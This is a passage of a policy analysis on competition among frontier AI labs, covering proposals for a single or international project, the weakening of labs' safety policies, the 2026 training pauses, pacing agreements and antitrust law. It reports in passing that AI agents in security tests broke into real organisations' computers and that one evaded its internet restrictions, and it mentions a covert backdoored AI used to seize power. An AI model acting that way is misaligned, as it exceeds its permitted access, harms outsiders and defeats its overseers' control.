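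A single project would reduce racing within the West, though perhaps by less than it seems, because teams inside the project could still compete with one another. The West would also lose the useful side of competition, in which companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's chips could speed up its progress and increase its lead, leaving more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by combining its own projects, and it might centralise more efficiently. A large government project could also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to stop once they were ahead. Nobody Qian spoke to in Washington could say how large a lead would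 be enough, which supports this last doubt.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend than several companies, and it could draw on the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies would probably attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks centralisation would do more to keep stolen models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

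Forethought's main concern is that a single project could concentrate power. Rival labs have the expertise to notice when a competitor is behaving dangerously and a reason to expose it. Competition also forces them to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of the world access. A single project could keep its most capable AI for itself. A small group within the project might secretly make the AI loyal to them, which few outsiders could detect, and then use it to take control of the government.

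To try to prevent this, the project's designers could let many companies adapt and sell its models, require it to disclose its capabilities, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold, because a project with no rivals could change or ignore them without losing customers to a competitor. DeepMind's experience inside Google somewhat supports this view, since Google could abandon safeguards that no outsider could enforce.

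Forethought's case is weakest where it compares a single project with several companies whose race the government has brought under control. Forethought considers such control fairly achievable, but almost two years later the White House accord still had no penalties and no limit on speed. Compared with an unrestrained race, a single project looks better than it does in Forethought's note, although the danger of concentrated power remains the same.

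### Sharing control between countries

Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a single project carry out the largest training runs at highly secure sites. The project would be a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, with control divided among the governments. He argues that it would have more legitimacy than a project belonging to one country or a few technology companies, and that its technology would be harder to misuse.

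The partnership would begin with a pilot project, expand if that succeeded, and then absorb the remaining projects. Two other institutions would support it. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear power stations, would check that countries were following safety rules. A treaty would stop countries that lacked approved rules from importing the most advanced chips, which would give governments and companies a reason to join.

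A partnership would reduce the number of developers only if it absorbed the other projects. OpenAI became one more competitor because it had no power to make Google stop. A partnership alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also add a competitor. Governments would have to compel the companies to join or make membership more valuable than independence.

Belfield expected rising costs to help. He estimated that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, more than almost any company could afford. This argument now looks less persuasive because the hyperscalers already invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and companies that can raise so much money have less need of a government partner.

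The main objection to an allied project is that it would exclude China. It could end the race among Western companies while intensifying the race with China, and Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last in his plan. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which may be too slow if AGI is as near as Hassabis believes.

A project that included China would avoid the split. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a possible international scientific effort like the Large Hadron Collider or the International Space Station. They came to think that any lasting settlement would have to guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments, whoever built the AI. Without that guarantee, a country falling behind might attack out of fear for its existence.

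No country has ever opened its most sensitive military technology to a rival in the way such a project would require. Physicists at a particle accelerator can share their results without giving anyone a weapon, but a lab that shared a very powerful AI might give its partners the means to dominate it. The first government to obtain the AI could also break its promise to respect the others, who might by then be too weak to enforce it.

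## What has competition done to the labs' safety practices?

In September 2023, Anthropic published rules for deciding when one of its models would be too dangerous to train or release. By December 2025, twelve developers had published similar rules. Over the same period, reporters found that OpenAI was giving its testers less time, and Google published the safety results for a major model three weeks late. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also kept the option of doing less if their rivals do less. Competition clearly contributed to some of these changes, but other explanations fit several of them about as well.

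### How safety policies spread

Most frontier safety policies work the same way. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it in advance. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to protect it against theft and misuse before releasing it. For the most dangerous abilities, some developers promise to stop building the model until they have the right protection.

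METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that AI companies adopt safety policies setting limits on their models' risks. Anthropic was the first to adopt one, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies joined later.

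Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a policy by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR didn't count as policies for severe risks.

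This is the best evidence for the race to the top that Anthropic hoped for. Anthropic accepted a restriction that no law required, and its two closest competitors adopted similar ones within eight months. But governments were pressing all three at the time. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and companies made the Seoul promises at the next summit. Nobody can tell how many would have copied Anthropic if no government had asked. California and the European Union have since written parts of these policies into law.

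The number of policies is also a poor measure of their strength. METR found that nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development. xAI's and Amazon's included only conditions for halting release, and Cohere's included neither.

Two labs adopted at least one similar precaution within months of each other. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had proof that its model could give novices this help, and both accepted that their filters would sometimes block legitimate scientists. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, but the two companies' models were reaching similar levels of ability at about the same time,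 so each company may have been following its own policy.

### Less time to test

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch the model before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI launched it on 13 May, the day before the conference opened.

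The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had been giving testers less time to evaluate its models before release. One person who had tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 recalled having six months. For o3, which OpenAI was about to release, some testers had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that it had automated many of its tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

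GPT-4o is the clearest case of a lab shortening its tests because of a rival, since the rival, the event and the motive were all reported, and the date fits. The longer trend toward shorter tests is harder to interpret. GPT-4 was a large step beyond OpenAI's earlier models, so it needed more testing than a model that improves slightly on the last one, and by 2025 OpenAI was also releasing models more often. But OpenAI had no close competitor in early 2023, so we would also expect this trend if competition shortens tests.

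OpenAI has since disclosed that outside testing of its flagship model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). None of the other companies in the index disclosed how their outside testing relates to internal use, so OpenAI may not be unusual.

Google's lapse was more in reporting than in testing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025, but didn't publish a summary of the safety results until 16 April. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for all significant new models. Google said the release was experimental and it had already tested the model. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking its Seoul promises too.

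The delay kept outsiders from checking Google's work during the model's first three weeks in public use. It isn't evidence that Google skipped any tests. Google was trying hard to catch up with OpenAI, which may be why it released the model before the paperwork was ready, but disorganisation would also explain it.

### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI rewrote its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version defines two levels of danger. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

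The revision added a clause about other developers. As quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full policy limits this considerably. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that a rival has acted this way, and it may then lower its own safeguards only on these conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
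- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI normally requires 8. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with a score of 5, the last condition lets OpenAI go down to 6. If another company then releases one with a score of 2, OpenAI can go down to 3, provided it still judges the added risk to be small. Two labs that follow this rule can't keep lowering each other's safeguards, because each has to stay stricter than the lab it is responding to. The danger comes from a developer with no such rule, which is more likely to exist when there are more developers.

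Google DeepMind adopted a looser clause two months before OpenAI. In its Frontier Safety Framework, it describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warns that its decision to adopt them may depend on whether other developers do too. It kept this wording in the September 2025 version. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to announce when it relies on the clause or to stay stricter than its competitors.

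Anthropic kept a firmer promise for longer. In its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, it accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't follow similar rules. But many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

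Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason. Anthropic argues that if one lab paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

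The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay its work in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that is helping to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
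| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |

Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to race would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but doesn't commit to doing so.

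The second promise also becomes weaker as the number of competitors grows, because any one that can't make a strong safety case releases Anthropic from it. Suppose, for illustration, that each competitor has an 80 per cent chance of being able to make a strong case, independently of the others. With one competitor, Anthropic would have to match its precautions 80 per cent of the time. With four, the chance that all of them qualify falls to 41 per cent, and with eight it falls to 17 per cent.

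OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also differ in what each lab must do when it knows little about its rivals. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that a competitor has been careless, so secrecy among its rivals favours caution. Anthropic has to delay only once it has strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to tell, so secrecy makes a delay less likely.

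One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates don't fit this well, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made their own commitments depend on rivals about a year earlier, although the promise Anthropic gave up was the strongest of the three. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so it hadn't immediately followed Anthropic.

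Anthropic had also softened its rules for reasons it didn't link to competitors. In 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full assessments of its models from three months to six, because frequent testing left its staff too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it decided that its next level of security didn't have to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet that level. Anthropic said the threats in question didn't depend on employees stealing the model. That may be right, but rewriting a standard a week before having to meet it invites suspicion. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February to July 2026.

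### How the labs are graded

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in up to six areas, including risk assessment, present harms and whistleblowing. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as zero.

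The table also shows the grades in two of the areas. "Safety policy" covers the published frontier safety policies, and "extreme risks" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Score | Previous edition (late 2025) | Safety policy | Extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
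| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not included | F | F |

OpenAI's grade is borderline, because a C+ is worth 2.3 and the institute gives the company a C+ at one point in its text.

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. This is weak evidence that safety practices got worse, because the institute added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. The experts also choose how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them grade every area.

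Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. One reviewer objected that the developers no longer considered themselves bound to apply their rules strictly when competitors don't have similar ones, which could start a race to the bottom.

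The three labs with the best grades are among the leaders in capability, and most of the companies with the worst grades are trying to catch up. This fits the private race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where weaker teams cut their precautions to make up for a lack of ability. But the leaders can also afford larger safety teams, and they face more questions from journalists and governments. Meta doesn't fit the pattern, since its grade improved while it was trying to catch up.

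The grades partly measure how much a company publishes. The experts can't inspect a company's security or check most of its claims, so a careful but secretive developer would do badly. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary ones have failed. But the experts are mostly well-known academics, and anyone can check their complaints about the policies against the policies themselves.

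### The pauses of 2026

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both discovered that AI agents in their security tests had broken into real organisations' computers. Each had to decide whether to slow down while its competitors carried on.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks. *Path to Astra*, its September account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, added that OpenAI had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

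OpenAI stopped much more of its work in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company promised to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given.

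The table sets these decisions beside releases by other companies, as dated by Bloomberg, Reuters, 9to5Mac and other news outlets.

| Who slowed down | What it stopped | What its rivals released around that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August), SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August), an experimental DeepSeek model (21 August) |
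| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training for several weeks | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September) |
| OpenAI, late September | Most work with tools on its best models, and the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (30 September, with restricted access) |

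Both labs slowed down without waiting for others to join them. In the simplest race models, a lab that does this gives its competitors an advantage and gains nothing. Only six months earlier, Anthropic had argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Its pause didn't break its policy, because it had said it might pause in situations the policy doesn't cover.

There is little sign that the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August led competitors to slow down. Each company paused because of incidents it had caused. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry had no need to slow down. That month, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI did begin calling for joint pacing of development.

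Anthropic moved ahead on at least one measure while OpenAI was having these difficulties. The testing company Artificial Analysis had the two labs' best models tied at 53 points on 7 September, but by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. OpenAI's September pause can't have caused Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 before OpenAI announced the pause, and a model takes months to build. But OpenAI did give up a chance to respond quickly when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

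Investors don't appear to have punished OpenAI for pausing some of its training. Bloomberg reported on 29 September that the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. A few weeks is too short to measure the effects of a pause. But if a lab can stop some of its training without scaring off investors or losing most of its customers, caution may hurt its business less than the labs fear.

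The incidents also gave the labs strong reasons to stop that had nothing to do with their rivals. Their agents had harmed outsiders, who could sue, and a US senator opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. Continuing the same training could have caused more break-ins. The pauses are good evidence that a lab will slow down after an embarrassing accident, but much weaker evidence that it would slow down for a danger only its own researchers could see.

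The August pause also did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model that it considered extremely dangerous. OpenAI's policy requires it to halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, classified Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, and began releasing Astra on 3 September, with the model's advanced hacking abilities available only to a small group.

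Whether OpenAI followed its own policy depends on whether those safeguards were good enough. Its chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides whether they were. An internal safety group advises on the decision but can't block it, although OpenAI's board can reverse it.

OpenAI launched Astra two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, but the timing is poor evidence that OpenAI was hurrying to respond. American and Chinese developers made at least eight notable releases between 10 August and 30 September, about one every six days, so almost any date would have been close to a competitor's launch. The evidence about GPT-4o's launch is stronger because reporters found people who explained why OpenAI had chosen that week.

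A lab can also lose business by keeping to a safety rule. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in 2026 after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. xAI, by contrast, has committed to deploying AI for the military "without ideological constraints". Competition lets a customer that dislikes one lab's limits go to another.

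### Would a lab with no rivals be more careful?

Companies may neglect safety even without competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes several reasons AI developers might spend too little on it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the reasons come from long-standing economic research.

Competition weakens some of the labs' incentives to invest in safety. A lab that spends months developing a safety technique pays for all the work, while its competitors can copy the result. An accident at one lab would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so each lab bears only part of the damage its carelessness could do. A lone developer would receive all the benefit of its safety research and bear all the reputational damage from its accidents.

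Even a lab with no competitors could have reasons to underinvest in safety. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little more financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost ten times its value than one that would cost twice its value. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident, and people find it hard to take a disaster seriously if it has never happened before.

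Anthropic probably changed its policy because of both competition and the difficulty of securing its models. Even with no competitors, its security team would have struggled to protect a very powerful model from the world's best-funded spies, but the company could have waited for a solution and lost much less by waiting. Its stated reason, competition, is therefore believable, but a company that fears it can't keep a promise may also find it more comfortable to blame its rivals than to admit it isn't ready.

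Many specialists think competition is among the most serious dangers in AI. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. After three rounds, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. They put the chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent (margin of error about 12 to 22 per cent) if companies and governments carried on as they were.

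Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these figures describe what the experts believed and can't show how often competition causes harm. The definition of a catastrophe was also broad enough to include both a financial loss of more than $100 billion and a million deaths, so the experts may have been picturing very different events. The description of the risk assumed that an AI race would make developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the survey couldn't test whether it does.

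The experts were more optimistic about competition than about some of the other risks. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to assume that companies and governments took practical steps to reduce the dangers, they still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, including the extreme centralisation of power but not competition.

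## Can the leading firms agree to slow down, and would it be legal?

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chairman of Google DeepMind all publicly supported slowing the development of frontier AI. By early December, none of their companies had announced an agreement to limit the pace of development. Under such an agreement, each company would have to trust competitors it can't easily inspect. An agreement among competitors to produce less or to improve their products more slowly also risks violating American antitrust law.

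### Why a small group helps

In an agreement among *n* companies, each company has a reason to check on every other, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Companies | Pairs | Relationships with one central inspector | Chance that all keep their word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 35% |
| 30 | 435 | 30 | 4% |

The last column assumes that each company has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, whatever the others do. In practice, larger groups would probably do even worse, since a company that sees a partner cheat has less reason to keep its own promise.

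If companies inspect each other, every pair needs its own relationship, whereas a central inspector needs only one with each company. Three companies need three relationships either way, but for thirty companies a central inspector reduces the number from 435 to 30. The five American labs with the most compute form ten pairs. Adding the four leading Chinese developers makes 36 pairs, 20 of which join an American company to a Chinese one.

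### Why it may not be enough

Suppose a lab that has agreed to slow down could gain $10 billion from a secret training run, and its partners have a one-in-four chance of catching it. The penalty would have to exceed $40 billion for cheating to lose money on average. No voluntary agreement includes a fine that large, and courts generally won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so the partners might not be able to sue.

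Detecting violations would also be hard. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion essay in The New Indian Express, explains why using two arms treaties. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them. The SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has offered SALT as a model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Having few parties doesn't help with this, because a lab with fewer rivals can't see into their data centres any better.

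The third difficulty is that a developer outside the agreement could keep racing. The same essay describes a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, both players want to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, so better inspection could solve the problem. In another, the leader pauses while the second player speeds up to overtake it. Inspection wouldn't help in that case, because the second player wants to race. As the winner's advantage grows, any agreement is rational under fewer conditions.

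### From sharing information to calling for a slowdown

The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, pays for independent safety research. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. Felstead notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public. He thinks an intermediary like the forum suits general principles and some exchange of information, while direct agreements between labs could include binding commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a direct arrangement in 2025, when they tested each other's models, but neither that nor the forum's work limited how fast the firms develop AI.

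In the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" of 28 July 2026, the signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More than 1,200 people had signed within a day. According to Fortune (2026), the signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of safety, Anca Dragan.

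The signers asked only for the means to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the letter on similar terms, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the mood as a belief that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work without waiting for the other, though the pauses were brief and followed accidents of their own.

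On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that labs should slow down now. He had two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because labs were using it to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He proposed three steps:

- Labs give independent evaluators lasting access to their systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
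- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on development. The law firm Holland & Knight describes one form this could take, in which a model that shows a certain dangerous ability has to pass set safety checks before the lab develops it further. Labs could also limit training compute, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.
- Democracies seek agreements with other governments, including China's. These range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a complete pause.

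Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably to the essay the same day, and Altman promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. But their responses didn't commit them to the essay's second step, and the four men didn't name a limit that they would all accept.

President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Chinese state media objected to Amodei's wish to widen the American lead while slowing down. China Daily called his proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

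### A standards body, and what the labs had done by December

The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies were already talking privately about a joint standards body before Amodei published his essay. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

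Government oversight is an important part of FINRA's design. FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. The three labs plan to start their copy without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had wanted a government partner. The White House drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree among themselves first. This account comes from 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

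The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors, and specify how labs should carry out promises they have already made. The planners haven't settled who can join, whether the body would run tests itself, or how to define a frontier model. They don't expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though it might include them later if their models become capable enough. The labs hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and there was no public sign of a launch by early December.

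The companies have made more progress on promises each can keep alone. OpenAI signed contracts with four outside evaluators in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to the company.

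On 3 December, the six signatories of September's White House accord agreed to deadlines. Each is to hire an external auditor and set up an internal monitoring team by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, also signed a text promising to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. The French presidency's announcement of the text gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

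All of these promises concern how carefully the companies work, so a lab could keep every one and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. In Gan's race model, safety audits of this kind lowered the danger without slowing the labs, but a common pace lowered it far more. The companies have made the least progress on agreements about pace, which might help most but are also the most likely to break the law.

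### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between companies, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the law only to unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Examples include price fixing and agreements to restrict output. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

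The choice between the two tests would probably decide a case about pacing. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an output restriction, since the companies would be limiting the quality of their products or how fast they improve. If the court saw it as an agreement whose only purpose was to limit production, even an excellent safety argument probably wouldn't make it legal.

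In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense of an agreement among competitors. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court applied the rule of reason but struck down the ban, because a company can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition is harmful. Labs that say competition forces them to neglect safety would be making a very similar argument. They could reply that the engineers were protecting their fees, while a pause would cost the labs sales, but they would have to persuade a judge that the difference matters.

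Sharing safety findings is much less risky. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the policy covered information such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, but not prices, output or business plans. Three hypothetical agreements between AI labs show where the legal limit might fall.

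| Agreement | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| Each lab warns the others about a new trick for getting around safeguards | Low risk, because it closely resembles the sharing approved in 2014 |
| All the labs use the same safety test before a release, but each sets its own schedule | Uncertain, and riskier if the test keeps competitors out |
| No lab trains a model above a certain size for a year | High risk, because it directly limits what the companies produce |

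Learning how to block an attack doesn't make a company lose customers. But if labs agree to limit training, customers wait longer for better products and can't switch to a company that would have supplied them sooner. Pacing helps safety only if no lab can gain by going faster, and this same restraint on competition creates the antitrust problem.

### Partial shelter

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies some protection when they do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days, anyone who wins an antitrust suit over the venture can recover legal costs and actual damages, but not the usual triple damages.

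This would suit a joint laboratory for safety testing, but it would do little to help firms slow down together, because the Act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research. For example, two labs could register a project to study how models deceive people, but registering it wouldn't protect a promise to stop training larger models outside the project.

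Labs have also had less official advice than usual. In December 2024, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 but hadn't published one by the summer, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral.

A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. A favourable answer means the department doesn't intend to sue, but customers still can. Only Congress can create an exemption from antitrust law. Congress could also require every lab to slow down, in which case the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

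### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

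The plaintiffs' case rests mainly on what the companies' leaders said in public on 12 September. They also point to the July letter as a sign that coordination began earlier. They object to competitors deciding together to slow down. As ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026) explains, they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

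The plaintiffs' hardest task may be to show that there was an agreement. Three executives can separately praise a rival's essay without promising him or one another anything, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to prove a conspiracy. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the supposed agreement, and Google announced a new Gemini model eight days after that. On the other hand, the companies had been holding private talks. According to the reports, the talks were about standards, but the plaintiffs will presumably want to see the records.

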